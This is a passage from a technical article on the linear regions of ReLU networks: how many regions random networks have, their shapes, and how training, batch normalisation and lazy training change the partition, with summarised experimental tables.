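Write S for the variance of z(t), Q for the variance of V, and K for the covariance between them. The density of z(t) at zero is 1/√(2πS). When z(t) = 0, the slope V is normal with mean zero and variance Q − K²/S, so the average of |V| is √(2/π) × √(Q − K²/S). Multiplying the two factors gives

(1/π) √(Q/S − K²/S²).

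The formula is exact for any given earlier layers, however narrow the network is. In the first layer, S = β + γt², Q = γ and K = γt, so it simplifies to √(βγ) / (π(β + γt²)).

In later layers, S, Q and K depend on the random layers before them. For example, S is β plus γ times the average squared output of the previous layer. A pre-activation is equally likely to be positive or negative, so ReLU halves its average square. In wide layers, the averages over neurons barely differ from one random draw to another, and S, Q and K approach Hₖ + Gₖt², Gₖ and Gₖt. Here Hₖ is the variance of the pre-activation at t = 0 and Gₖ is the variance of its slope, with

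Hₖ = β + γHₖ₋₁/2 and Gₖ = γGₖ₋₁/2,

starting from H₁ = β and G₁ = γ. The expected number of switches per unit length for a neuron in layer k is then

√(HₖGₖ) / (π(Hₖ + Gₖt²)).

This is exact for the first layer. For later layers it is an approximation that improves as the layers get wider, with the number of layers fixed.

Özkan and Hirsch also proved that the expected number of switches that leave no kink in the output goes to zero as the layers widen. They note that Kogan and colleagues had already found the same density for He scaling, but by starting from an infinitely wide network.

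### A worked example

With He scaling and a bias variance of 1, Gₖ is 2 in every layer and Hₖ is k. Integrating the density from −1 to 1 gives

(2/π) arctan √(2/k)

expected switches per neuron. This is about 0.61 in the first layer, 0.50 in the second and 0.44 in the third. Three layers of 100 neurons therefore produce about 154 switches on average, which divide the interval into about 155 regions.

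The arctangent in the formula can be drawn as an angle at a point directly above the origin of the input line, at a height of √(Hₖ/Gₖ). The expected number of switches on any segment of the line is the angle that the segment spans from this point, divided by 180 degrees. In the example, the height is 0.71 for layer 1, 1 for layer 2 and 1.22 for layer 3, so the interval from −1 to 1 spans 109, 90 and 78 degrees respectively. Later layers have fewer expected switches in this interval because their switches are more spread out.

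The whole line spans 180 degrees from any height, so the density integrates to an average of exactly one switch per neuron in every layer. A first-layer neuron always switches once, because its pre-activation changes linearly along the line. A later neuron may switch several times or never. Strictly, the theorem covers only bounded intervals, but the result agrees with an earlier experiment by Hanin and Rolnick, who counted regions along infinite lines through the origin and an MNIST digit. At initialisation, the number of regions was very close to the number of neurons.

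Smaller initial biases concentrate the first layer's switches near the origin without changing their total number. With one input, Hanin and Rolnick's bias variance of 10⁻⁶ puts the first layer's viewpoint only 0.0007 above the line, so half of the layer's switches fall within 0.0007 of the origin. There are a thousand times as many switches per unit length at the origin as with a bias variance of 1. A count of regions in a small part of the input space may therefore depend heavily on the size of the initial biases.

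### How well the formula fits

Özkan and Hirsch tested the formula on 500 to 2,000 random networks per architecture. They located every switch exactly by solving linear equations, then counted the regions between −1 and 1. These networks had β = γ = 1, so the weights had half the variance of He scaling and the variance of the slope halved with each layer. For these settings, the formula predicts an average of 0.5 switches per neuron in the first layer, 0.33 in the second and 0.23 in the third.

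| Neurons in each hidden layer | Total neurons | Average number of regions in the simulation | Predicted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16 | 8.94 ± 0.05 | 9 |
| 64 | 64 | 33.08 ± 0.09 | 33 |
| 256 | 256 | 129.15 ± 0.17 | 129 |
| 16, 16 | 32 | 14.16 ± 0.11 | 14.33 |
| 64, 64 | 128 | 53.92 ± 0.21 | 54.33 |
| 256, 256 | 512 | 213.79 ± 0.43 | 214.33 |
| 128, 64 | 192 | 86.17 ± 0.36 | 86.33 |
| 64, 128 | 192 | 74.71 ± 0.42 | 75.67 |
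| 16, 16, 16 | 48 | 17.48 ± 0.18 | 18.01 |
| 64, 64, 64 | 192 | 68.72 ± 0.37 | 69.06 |
| 128, 128, 128 | 384 | 136.02 ± 0.50 | 137.11 |

The largest gap is about one region, even though some layers have only 16 neurons. Among the table's three networks with 192 neurons, those with more neurons in later layers have fewer regions on the interval. The formula gives 97 regions for a single layer of 192 neurons. So in a random network with these settings, extra depth makes the function simpler on this interval, although the sawtooth might suggest the opposite.

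For networks with more than one input, Özkan and Hirsch calculated the total size of the walls inside a ball (length for two inputs, area for three, and so on). In their simulations of nine architectures with two, three or five inputs, the measured size was between 95 and 101 percent of the predicted size. The total size does not determine the number of regions, because walls of the same total size can enclose many small regions or a few large ones.

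They also tried the formula on the Breast Cancer Wisconsin dataset, which contains 569 breast-tumour samples, each described by 30 measurements and labelled malignant or benign. For a segment between two samples, the viewpoint picture still works if the viewpoint lies in an extra dimension, at right angles to all 30 inputs. The networks had two hidden layers of 64 neurons. Before training, a segment between two malignant samples crossed 46.5 walls on average (predicted 47.1), and a segment between a malignant and a benign sample crossed 70.6 (predicted 71.0).

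Even in an untrained network, about 50 percent more walls lie between samples of different classes than between two malignant samples. The predicted number of walls depends only on the positions of the two samples and the distribution of the weights, so the difference comes from the data. Finding that a trained network has more walls between classes than within them is therefore not evidence of learning on its own.

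### The shape of the polytopes

Fan and colleagues describe the shape of a polytope by its number of faces, the flat sides where it meets its neighbours. Each neuron contributes one inequality and therefore at most one face, so no polytope has more faces than the network has neurons.

Most polytopes have far fewer. In the earlier example, the ten lines cut one another into 100 pieces, and each piece is a side of two regions. The 56 regions therefore have an average of 200/56, or about 3.6, sides. As the number of lines grows, this average approaches 4. For d inputs, Gaines and Bi show that the average approaches 2d, the upper limit mentioned earlier. Adding neurons creates more polytopes, but their average number of sides stays about the same.

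Fan and colleagues give an intuitive reason why depth does not make the polytopes more complicated. To gain many faces, a polytope would need several walls from later layers to meet inside it, and most polytopes are too small for that to be likely. They also prove an upper bound on the average number of faces. Gaines and Bi say the earlier bounds from Fan's group hold only for large networks and under extra assumptions, such as having no biases.

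Some networks have much more complicated polytopes. In one design by Fan and colleagues, all the hyperplanes of the first layer meet at a single point and form a cone with n faces. The second layer slices the cone many times, with weights so large that the cuts barely extend into the regions outside it. As the weights go to infinity, the average number of faces per polytope approaches n. This does not contradict Gaines and Bi's theorem, because more than d hyperplanes meet at one point only for exceptional weights, which a random draw has probability zero of producing.

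Fan and colleagues also examined random networks with three inputs, using four common initialisation methods. They picked 8,000 random points in a cube and counted the faces of the polytopes containing them. In a network with four hidden layers of 40 neurons, most of these polytopes had between 4 and 10 faces, out of a possible 160. They informally call a polytope "simple" if it has fewer faces than half the number of neurons, which is a very generous threshold. The sampling also favours large polytopes, since a random point is more likely to land in one. The theorem is stronger evidence that polytopes are simple, because it covers every polytope in the network and limits the average number of faces to 6 for three inputs.

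For image networks, the upper limit on the number of faces can be as uninformative as the limit on the number of regions. With 784 inputs, it is 1,568 faces, which is more than a network with 192 neurons could produce. Gaines and Bi's lower limit is more informative. Every region has at least as many neighbours as there are inputs or first-layer neurons, whichever is smaller. With 784 inputs and 64 first-layer neurons, every polytope has at least 64 neighbours.

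Getting from any region to any other requires crossing at most (m + 1)^L walls, where L is the number of hidden layers and m is the largest number of neurons in any of them. This bound doesn't depend on the number of inputs. It holds because a straight line between two regions crosses each first-layer wall at most once, so the first layer divides the line into at most m + 1 pieces. Each second-layer neuron can switch at most once on each piece, so the second layer leaves at most (m + 1)² pieces, and so on.

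For three layers of 100 neurons, this limit is about a million. The angle formula gives a much smaller typical number. A segment between two given inputs never spans more than 180 degrees, so in a wide random network, on average, each neuron switches at most about once and the segment crosses at most about 300 walls. Two inputs to which the network applies completely different formulas may be only a few hundred switches apart, even if the network has too many polytopes to list.

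### Why nobody counts them all

For one layer in general position, the formula gives the number of regions, but counting them is much harder in general. Stargalla and colleagues proved that it is #P-hard even for networks with one hidden layer, which means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of an arbitrary logical formula. Nobody knows an efficient way to do that. With two or more hidden layers, even a good approximation is hard to compute. These are worst-case results, so counting may be easier for a typical random network.

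Hanin and Rolnick counted regions by adding neurons one at a time. For each new neuron, their program checked which regions on its list the neuron's wall passed through and split each of those in two. This works well on a line or a plane, but the list grows roughly as the number of neurons to the power of the number of dimensions. With 64 first-layer neurons and 784 pixels, a computer that listed a billion regions per second would take almost 600 years to finish the first layer. Researchers who want to compare trained and untrained image networks therefore count regions along lines and planes, or examine the polytopes around a sample of inputs.

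## What does training change in the partition?

As training moves the boundaries between regions, the number of regions could rise or fall. It could also stay the same while the regions shift to other parts of the input space.

### The number of regions on MNIST

Hanin and Rolnick trained fully connected networks on MNIST for 20 epochs, or passes through the training images. In each of six runs, they drew 100 lines, each through the origin and a random training image, and counted the regions along each line. The average count per line started very close to the number of neurons and stayed near that value throughout training, falling slightly early on and then recovering.

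In their second paper, Hanin and Rolnick counted regions in planes through the origin and two training images. The count started near half the square of the number of neurons (1,800 for three layers of 20), dipped slightly, and then recovered.

The distance to the nearest boundary did the opposite, growing quickly at first and then shrinking more slowly. Its average stayed between about 0.4/n and 1.5/n, where n is the number of neurons, or between 0.002 and 0.008 for a network with 192 neurons. Hanin and Rolnick took these measurements at 10,000 random points with the same mean and variance in each pixel as the MNIST images. They got similar results at real training and test images, so after 20 epochs of training the boundaries were about as close to the data as to the random points.

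Researchers have speculated that a network might first learn general patterns, which need only large regions, and later fit individual images with smaller ones.

Hanin and Rolnick's theorem on the average number of regions covers trained weights only if the gradients stay below a fixed limit and the biases do not become too concentrated. They say there is no prior reason to expect these conditions to hold during training. They believe the limit on gradients holds in very wide networks, but they have not checked all the details. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that the number of regions stays low during training, and the evidence that it does is experimental.

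### Memorising random labels

Recognising digits may not require many regions, so Hanin and Rolnick tested a harder task by replacing some of the MNIST labels with random ones, which a network can only memorise. They used three layers of 32 neurons and averaged over 40 runs. The number of regions along a line started near 96, the number of neurons, and rose slightly more when more labels were random, but it always stayed within a small factor of its starting value. The upper limit for this architecture is 33³, or 35,937.

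Networks of the same size, trained to memorise random labels for random points in the plane, started with about 4,608 regions. The number rose modestly, with larger increases when there were more points, until the task became so hard that training failed. Changing the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights, did not increase the number much either. A rate of 0.001 gave the most regions, and at 0.01 the network failed to learn.

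Hanin and Rolnick's explanation is that a large number of regions requires either very steep slopes or slopes that are closely coordinated across neurons, and gradient descent has trouble finding either. In *Expressivity Saturation*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested a related limit on what training can find by training networks with three layers of equal width to fit functions of one input with a known number of straight pieces. They counted a fit as successful if the error was at most 0.02 everywhere. The smallest network that fitted a function with 16 pieces had 144 neurons. No network they tried, up to 192 neurons, fitted a function with 24 or 32 pieces.

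These networks were large enough to represent the functions, so the failures must come from training. A single layer of 32 neurons can exactly reproduce any continuous function with 32 straight pieces on an interval, using one neuron for the initial slope and one for each of the 31 bends.

### Experiments in which the number falls

Qi and colleagues also tested memorisation in the plane, again with three layers of 32 neurons. They gave random labels to random points in a square and counted every region that intersected the square. The table shows averages over five runs.

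| Number of points | Regions before training | After 10 epochs | After 1,000 epochs | After 50,000 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1,151 | 938 | 1,784 | 2,436 |
| 500 | 1,151 | 949 | 2,730 | 4,229 |
| 1,000 | 1,153 | 1,030 | 2,233 | 3,152 |
| 2,000 | 1,154 | 824 | 1,360 | 1,925 |
| 5,000 | 1,151 | 796 | 97 | 621 |
| 10,000 | 1,152 | 838 | 44 | 41 |

In every row the number of regions has dropped by epoch 10, as it did early in the MNIST experiments. With 2,000 points or fewer, it then rises above its starting value, to at most 3.7 times that value. With 5,000 or 10,000 points, it falls sharply. The network with 96 neurons ends up with fewer regions than a single layer of nine neurons could make, since nine straight lines can divide a square into 46 pieces.

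This conflicts with Hanin and Rolnick's result, which was a small increase for the same architecture with 5,000 random points. The results may differ because the two groups counted regions over different areas. Qi and colleagues counted only inside the square. Hanin and Rolnick's networks started with about as many regions as the estimate for the whole plane, which suggests that they counted over the whole plane. If training pushes a boundary out of the square, it disappears from Qi and colleagues' count but would remain in a count over the whole plane.

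The other likely reason is that training failed, since with 10,000 points the network of Qi and colleagues did not form an effective boundary between the two labels. The training method also made a large difference. With 5,000 points, the network had 452 regions after 10,000 epochs with Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, and 962 with plain stochastic gradient descent. Qi and colleagues count both as collapsed, but 962 is only 16 percent below the starting value.

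The five runs may also be less independent than they seem. Before training, their region counts have a standard deviation of at most three. Independently initialized networks of this depth should vary more than that, so the runs probably shared their initial weights.

The number of regions fell less in networks with three inputs, although these networks trained for only 100 epochs. A network with three layers of 32 neurons went from about 12,657 regions to 12,209 with 10,000 random points, and to 6,163 with 100,000.

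Fan and colleagues found that the number of regions can fall or rise during training. The number they found fell in a small network with two hidden layers of 20 neurons, trained to predict from five medical features whether a COVID-19 patient was at high risk. It rose in a cross-section of the input space of a different network, trained on MNIST for 480 epochs.

The fall in the number of regions on the COVID-19 data is hard to interpret. Fan and colleagues sampled 8,000 random points to find regions, which can reveal at most 8,000 regions and is more likely to miss small ones. If training enlarges some regions and shrinks others, the number found can fall even when the true number does not. They also describe the sampling area as a three-dimensional cube, although the network has five inputs.

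The task was very simple too. Each feature is either present or absent, so the 388,878 patient records contain at most 32 different inputs. The learning rate was 0.1, a hundred times the rate Hanin and Rolnick normally used.

Differences in the data, the training method and the counting method can therefore explain much of the disagreement, though none of these papers fully separates their effects. Among the exact counts, the number of regions fell to less than a tenth of its starting value only in networks that failed to learn their task. Training did not bring the number of regions close to its theoretical maximum in any of these papers.

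### Regions and accuracy

*Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks* (Muthivhi and van Zyl, 2026) compares networks trained with and without labels. A self-supervised network learns from unlabelled images, for instance by producing similar outputs for two altered copies of the same picture. Contrastive methods also push the outputs for different pictures apart, while self-distillation methods do not.

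For each training objective they used the same main network, or encoder, on a given dataset. They counted regions in a plane through three images from different classes, using MNIST and FashionMNIST, a similar collection of clothing pictures. After 100 epochs they found:

| Method | Type | Regions, MNIST | Accuracy, MNIST | Regions, FashionMNIST | Accuracy, FashionMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
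| Classifier | with labels | 12,817 | 88.0% | 78,178 | 80.1% |
| Triplet loss | with labels | 7,365 | 85.3% | 41,413 | 82.0% |
| SupCon | with labels | 11,349 | 85.6% | 40,988 | 80.7% |
| SimCLR | contrastive | 4,297 | 83.5% | 8,080 | 75.7% |
| MoCo | contrastive | 8,731 | 66.4% | 35,996 | 70.9% |
| SimSiam | self-distillation | 3,653 | 79.2% | 10,731 | 75.2% |
| BYOL | self-distillation | 3,730 | 67.7% | 20,946 | 76.4% |

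Muthivhi and van Zyl conclude that self-supervised methods reach comparable accuracy with far fewer regions. This fits SimCLR on MNIST, but MoCo has twice as many regions as SimCLR and is much less accurate. On FashionMNIST, the classifier has almost twice as many regions as the network trained with triplet loss and is slightly less accurate. The number of regions is therefore a poor predictor of how well a network performs.

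Most of the self-supervised networks lost regions early and then slowly gained some back. The paper is inconsistent about networks trained with labels. A figure caption describes a slight fall followed by a rapid rise, but the main text describes a rapid rise followed by a slight fall. According to the text, the number of regions for SupCon on MNIST rose by 137 percent within ten epochs, a much larger change than Hanin and Rolnick saw in their MNIST classifiers.

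A very low region count can still be a warning sign. Self-distillation can fail when a network gives nearly the same output for every picture, which also makes the outputs for two copies of one picture match. To provoke this failure, Muthivhi and van Zyl removed a component of SimSiam that normally helps prevent it. After about 150 training steps, only around 5 percent of the original regions were left. The spread of the network's outputs, the usual measure of this failure, began its steady decline only at about step 400.

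The regions had almost the same average number of sides for every method, between 3.52 and 3.57 on both datasets. This is just below the limit of 4 that Gaines and Bi's theorem sets for typical networks with two inputs. A network restricted to a plane is itself a network with two inputs, so this average mostly reflects the geometry of planes. The average area of the regions adds little to the region count, because the windows were roughly the same size for every method and fewer regions therefore meant larger ones.

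For the full input space, Fan and colleagues examined the polytopes around 200 random images in a trained convolutional network. They found 1,677 faces per polytope on average, out of a possible 26,796, and described the polytopes as simple. But Gaines and Bi's limit already keeps the average over all polytopes to 1,568, so the low number of faces is no evidence of an effect of training. (The sampled average can exceed the limit because the sampling favours large polytopes.)

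### Segments within and between classes

Counts averaged over many lines or planes can hide changes that depend on the class of the data. Özkan and Hirsch looked for such changes in the breast cancer data. They measured the same segments before and after training, so any change had to come from the networks.

They split the 569 samples into training and test sets in ten different ways and trained five networks on each split, for 300 epochs. They did this for two architectures, which gave 50 networks of each, and both classified about 97 percent of the test samples correctly. As a control, they also measured segments between random points. These points had the same spread as the data in each of the 30 features but no relation to actual tumours. The average changes in the number of switches along a segment were:

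| Ends of the segment | Two layers of 64 | Three layers of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Two malignant samples | −24.1% | −27.3% |
| Two benign samples | −22.5% | −25.9% |
| One malignant and one benign | +18.6% | +15.5% |
| Two random points (control) | −4.3% | −9.2% |

For the segments between real samples, the change had the same direction in all 50 networks of each architecture.

The untrained two-layer networks already had about 1.5 times as many switches between samples from different classes as between two malignant samples, because of where the samples lie. Applying the average changes raises this ratio to about 2.4, and only the increase is evidence of learning.

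The changes were larger in later layers. In the networks with three layers, they were:

| Ends of the segment | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two malignant samples | −7.7% | −27.1% | −48.5% |
| Two benign samples | −7.6% | −26.1% | −45.1% |
| One malignant and one benign | +7.6% | +10.1% | +30.5% |
| Two random points (control) | 0.0% | −10.4% | −17.7% |

The control segments also lost switches in the second and third layers, so part of the fall within classes may be unrelated to class. The rise between classes goes against this trend.

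Most of the change happened by epoch 150 to 300. In additional runs on a single split, Özkan and Hirsch tried three variances for the initial biases and three training lengths. In all nine combinations, the number of switches fell within classes and rose between classes. With the largest initial biases, training mainly added switches between classes rather than removing them within classes.

These results help explain how the totals on MNIST could change so little. Gains on some segments and losses on others partly cancel in an overall average, and Hanin and Rolnick did not separate their lines by class. The breast cancer result needs repeating on other data, because all ten splits reuse the same 569 samples. Özkan and Hirsch say that their random control segments do not exactly match the geometry of the real ones.

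### Boundaries near the data

Counting the switches along a segment does not show where they occur. In *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here Is Why*, Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024) measured the density of regions near data points, which they call local complexity. According to Özkan and Hirsch's summary of the results, regions migrate away from the data late in training and towards the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes. The paper studies grokking, in which a network starts to do well on new data long after it has fitted its training data almost perfectly.

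Training can change local complexity a great deal while the total number of regions stays the same. Suppose a network has one input, six neurons in a single layer, and data clustered around −2 and 2. Each neuron switches on or off at one point, so six distinct points give seven regions. If three of these points start in each cluster and training moves all six close to 0, there are still seven regions, but each cluster now lies inside one region.

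Hanin and Rolnick saw no such migration in their MNIST networks, where random points and real images were about equally far from the nearest boundary. Both results can be right, because Hanin and Rolnick trained their networks for only 20 epochs, while Humayun and colleagues describe a late phase of training.

Patel and Montúfar (2025) formally defined local complexity as the density of regions over the input distribution. According to Özkan and Hirsch, Patel and Montúfar linked a fall in this density to optimisation and to low-dimensional representations, in which a layer's outputs vary in only a few directions. The formula for random neurons suggests why such a connection might exist. If a layer's outputs barely change when the input moves in some direction, the next layer's neurons have shallow slopes in that direction and will usually switch less often.

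Some training methods also place boundaries near the data directly. Batch normalisation is a standard step, usually inserted before the ReLU, that rescales each neuron's pre-activation using a mini-batch, the small group of examples that the network processes together. It subtracts the neuron's mean over the mini-batch, μ, and divides by the standard deviation. It then multiplies by a learned number γ and adds another learned number β. With v for the variance and ε for a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the neuron switches where

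γ(z − μ)/√(v + ε) + β = 0.

For a first-layer neuron, z = w·x + b and μ = w·m + b, where m is the average example in the mini-batch. The bias b cancels, and the boundary is the set of inputs x for which

w·(x − m) = −(β/γ)√(v + ε).

Training normally starts with γ = 1 and β = 0, so every boundary in the layer initially passes through the average example. As γ and β change, the boundaries can move away from it, but their distance from it still scales with the spread of the data. Without batch normalisation, an unlucky bias could put a boundary far from all the data.

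Qi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Time Batch Normalization Reshapes Local Partition Geometry in Piecewise-Affine Networks*, studied how this affects the number of regions in a small window around the data. If the boundaries are straight lines in a plane and no three meet at one point, the number of regions in the window is

1 + number of lines that cut the window + number of crossings inside it.

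Ten lines that cut a window divide it into 11 regions if they cross only outside it, and 56 if every pair crosses inside. Qi and colleagues trained networks on artificial data and on three image collections, including MNIST. Boundaries cut the windows more often in networks with batch normalisation. When they counted regions exactly in the plane, they found that most of the extra regions came from additional crossings inside the windows.

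Boundaries near the data are not necessarily a sign of learning. Balestriero and Baraniuk observed in 2022 that batch normalisation concentrates boundaries there even in randomly initialised networks, which have used the mean and spread of the data but no labels or gradient descent. An untrained control for a network with batch normalisation therefore needs the same normalisation, computed on the same data.

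The regions are still polytopes in a network with batch normalisation. After training, the network normalises with fixed means and variances instead of those of the current mini-batch, so the normalisation is an affine map and the earlier proof applies.

### Neighbouring regions with almost the same formula

Counting regions treats all boundaries equally, however little the formula changes across them. In the first example network, the formulas on either side of neuron γ's boundary differ by 3y − 5. If the last layer multiplied that neuron's output by 0.001 instead of 1, they would differ by only 0.001(3y − 5). The number of regions would be the same, but the two formulas would give almost identical outputs near the boundary.

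According to Qi and colleagues' summary, Gamba and colleagues (2022) argue in *Are All Linear Regions Created Equal?* that the density of regions may not capture how nonlinear a large modern network effectively is.

Özkan and Hirsch checked whether each switch in their networks produced a kink in the output. The number of kinks matched the number of switches in 159,094 of 159,100 measurements. The six exceptions all came from one trained network, in which a switch changed the slope by about one part in a billion, too little for their test to detect. Almost every boundary they counted therefore affected the output. But the test is sensitive enough to count changes far too small to matter for a diagnosis, so many regions could still be nearly redundant.

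One way to account for the size of the slope changes along a segment is to add up their absolute values. A hundred tiny changes may then contribute less than one large change. This total also needs to be compared with an untrained network's, because a random network's output bends too.

### Telling a trained partition from a random one

Counting the regions of a network that has learned its task along a few lines or planes will usually not show that it has been trained. The count tends to stay within a small factor of its starting value, which depends on the number of neurons, the initial biases and the area where the regions are counted. An extremely low count is more informative, but in these experiments it mostly indicated that training had failed. The average number of sides per region is even less useful, because geometry limits it for almost any weights.

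The clearest difference so far is that the boundaries in a trained network depend on the labels. In a random network, changing a sample's label from malignant to benign does not change the expected number of switches. After training, segments between classes cross more boundaries than expected from their positions, and segments within a class cross fewer. Random weights could produce a similar pattern by chance in a single network, but chance is very unlikely to explain the same direction of change in all 50 networks of both architectures.

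## Can a network learn while its partition stays random?

Ordinary training moves the boundaries between regions and changes the affine formula in each region at the same time, because the weights that place a neuron's boundary also determine its output. To separate the two effects, researchers have kept the boundaries at their random starting positions and trained only the formulas.

### Fixed breakpoints

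Take a network with one input and three neurons:

f(x) = a₁ ReLU(x) + a₂ ReLU(x − 1) + a₃ ReLU(x − 2).

The neurons switch on at 0, 1 and 2, whatever the output weights a₁, a₂ and a₃ are. The slope is zero below 0, a₁ between 0 and 1, a₁ + a₂ between 1 and 2, and a₁ + a₂ + a₃ above 2. With output weights (1, −2, 2), the last three slopes are 1, −1 and 1, so the graph rises to 1, falls to 0 and rises again. The output weights can produce any three slopes, so training can fit any three target values at the data points 1, 2 and 3 without moving a breakpoint.

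If the data points are at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, they all lie in one region, where the output is a₁x. The network can then fit only targets that lie on a straight line through the origin. Moving two breakpoints to positions between the data points would solve the problem. Adding many neurons with random breakpoints would probably solve it too, since some breakpoints would land between the data points.

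### Random-feature models

A random-feature model is a network with one hidden layer whose first-layer weights stay at their random starting values, so only the last layer learns. Its partition therefore does not change during training. The output is a weighted sum of fixed functions, which makes training a convex problem, with no local minima worse than the best solution. *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks* (Du, Poczós and colleagues, 2018) notes that such a model can fit its training data perfectly if it is wide enough.

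However, the formulas on different regions are not independent. When an input crosses the boundary of a neuron with input weights w and output weight a, the slopes of the output change by a·w. Training can scale this change or reverse its sign, but the direction of w stays random. In a model with 784 inputs and 100 neurons, training adjusts only the 100 weights in the last layer and leaves the 78,400 weights in the first layer fixed.

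Random boundaries can also be in the wrong places. *Training Two-Layer ReLU Networks with Gradient Descent is Inconsistent* (2020) analyses a one-input network in which each neuron is initially active for either all the positive data points or all the negative ones, as happens when every bias starts at zero. While these activation states last, the output is one straight line over the positive data and another over the negative data, no matter how many neurons there are.

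### Separate weights for the gate and the value

A neuron's gate is the 1 or 0 by which ReLU multiplies its pre-activation. In a ReLU neuron the same weights determine both factors. Fiat, Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2019), in *Decoupling Gating from Linearity*, gave each neuron two sets of weights, u for the gate and w for the value:

output = w·x if u·x ≥ 0, and 0 otherwise.

They drew u at random and kept it fixed. Gradient descent could not have trained u anyway, because a small change in u almost never changes the output. The values w could change, so a network with 784 inputs and 100 neurons now had 78,400 adjustable weights on the same random partition.

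The output is still linear on each region (these neurons have no biases), but it can jump at the boundaries, which a ReLU neuron's output never does. For example, suppose a neuron's gate is open where x₁ is positive, and the neuron outputs 3x₂ when the gate is open and 0 when it is closed. At x₂ = 2, its output jumps from 0 to 6 as x₁ passes zero.

In the theory of Fiat and colleagues, a network needs about as many adjustable weights as examples, up to a logarithmic factor, to memorise random labels for random points. In their experiments, networks with frozen gates and ordinary ReLU networks both needed about that many. When the networks were too small to memorise everything, the ReLU networks did somewhat better, but doubling the number of neurons was enough for the frozen-gate networks to match them.

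ReLU networks were also slightly better on MNIST and FashionMNIST, and visibly better at separating two classes of points with a flat boundary in 100 dimensions. Both kinds failed completely at parity, which means deciding whether a list of 100 plus and minus ones contains an even number of minus ones. All the networks had a single hidden layer, so the results are little evidence about the effect of depth.

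### Why very wide networks barely move their boundaries

Boundaries can stay almost where they were even when nobody freezes them. Du and colleagues studied a network with one hidden layer of m neurons and the output

f(x) = (1/√m) × (a₁ ReLU(w₁·x) + … + aₘ ReLU(wₘ·x)),

where each aᵣ is randomly 1 or −1 and the entries of each wᵣ come from a normal distribution with variance 1. The inputs have length 1. In their main theorem, training changes only the w's.

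Suppose training needs to raise the output at one input x by 1. About m/2 neurons are active at x. If the weights of each of these neurons move by 2/√m in the direction that raises the output, each neuron contributes (1/√m) × (2/√m) = 2/m, and together they contribute 1. Each neuron therefore has to move less as m grows.

Because x has length 1, a neuron's pre-activation at x changes by no more than its weights move, so only neurons whose pre-activation started within 2/√m of zero can switch. The starting pre-activations follow a normal distribution with variance 1, so about 16 percent of the neurons can switch at a width of 100, 1.6 percent at 10,000 and 0.16 percent at a million. The share shrinks in proportion to 1/√m, while the output still changes by 1.

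The number of neurons that switch can still grow with width, since a share of order 1/√m of m neurons is of order √m neurons. In a wide network, an input may therefore leave its original polytope during training even though nearly all neurons keep the same on or off state for that input.

Du and colleagues proved that such a network can fit all its training data this way. When training corrects the output at one example, the outputs at other examples shift too. The size of the shift depends on the product x·x′ of the two inputs and on the share of neurons that are on for both. In a wide random network this share is

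1/2 − θ/360,

where θ is the angle between the inputs in degrees. For an angle of 60 degrees the share is 1/3, compared with 1/2 for two identical inputs, and x·x′ is 1/2 instead of 1. A correction at one input therefore shifts the output at the other by a third as much. If few neurons switch, these proportions hardly change during training, and the error shrinks exponentially to zero.

The theorem assumes that no two training inputs are parallel, that the labels are bounded and that the steps of gradient descent are small. It also requires a width of order n⁶ for n examples, which is 10¹⁸ neurons for 1,000 examples, before counting other factors in the bound. Du and colleagues trained much narrower networks on 1,000 random points with random labels, and found that both the share of neurons that switched and the largest movement of any neuron's weights fell as the width grew. *Stochastic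 Gradient Descent Optimizes Over-parameterized Deep ReLU Networks* (Zou, Cao and colleagues, 2018) proves that the weights of deep networks can stay close to their starting values while training reaches the lowest possible loss.

### Why ordinary networks depart from this

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, call this behaviour lazy training and trace it to the scale of the output rather than to width alone. If the factor in front of the sum were 1/m instead of 1/√m, each neuron in the example would have to move by 2 however wide the network was, so the boundaries would move a long way.

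To compare the two scalings, Chizat and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer to reproduce the output of a three-neuron network with 100 inputs. With the factor 1/√m, the error on new data grew as the networks became wider, but with 1/m it stayed close to zero. In a version with two inputs, a lazy and a non-lazy network both fitted the training data almost perfectly. The non-lazy network's neurons turned towards the directions of the three target neurons, while the lazy network's neurons hardly moved.

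The usual random initialisation leads to lazy training if every layer becomes infinitely wide. Chizat and colleagues argue that networks that perform well in practice are far from this limit. They tested two convolutional networks, VGG-11 and a ResNet, on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Multiplying the output by 10⁷ made training lazy, and on average 100 percent of the neurons' on/off states were the same after training as before. The lazy VGG-11 reached 61.7 percent test accuracy, compared with 89.7 percent for the ordinary one. The ResNet reached 56.7 percent with lazy training and 91.0 percent with ordinary training.

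These gaps could have causes other than frozen boundaries. The lazy networks classified only 61.0 and 55.0 percent of their training images correctly, while the ordinary ones reached over 99 percent. Chizat and colleagues attribute the poor fit to a numerical problem that makes gradient descent very slow in some directions. They also quote 84.2 percent for a different method based on random features, so a model can do better than 61.7 percent without learning its features.

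### Gates from one network, values from another

A fairer test compares networks that all fit their training data. *Neural Path Features and Neural Path Kernel* (Lakshminarayanan and Singh, 2020) makes this comparison using pairs of networks with the same architecture. In each pair, the first network processes the image and supplies the gates. The second processes the same image with its own weights, but multiplies each pre-activation by the corresponding gate from the first. The second network's output is therefore affine on each polytope of the first.

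The experiment had three versions. In the first, the gates came from a random network that never changed. In the second, they came from a fully trained ReLU network, also frozen, while the value network learned from new random weights. In the third, the two networks learned together. This required gates that open gradually instead of switching between 0 and 1, so the third version is not exactly affine on polytopes.

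All the networks reached almost 100 percent accuracy on their training data. Their test accuracies, in percent, were:

| Network and data | Training method | Frozen random gates | Gates from a trained network | Gates learned separately | Ordinary ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | SGD | 95.9 | 97.1 | 97.9 | 97.9 |
| Fully connected, MNIST | Adam | 96.0 | 97.8 | 98.2 | 98.1 |
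| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | SGD | 58.9 | 63.1 | 63.2 | 67.0 |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | Adam | 64.9 | 71.4 | 69.5 | 72.4 |
| Convolutional with averaging, CIFAR-10 | SGD | 67.4 | 78.5 | 74.6 | 78.9 |
| Convolutional with averaging, CIFAR-10 | Adam | 67.1 | 79.7 | 77.1 | 80.3 |

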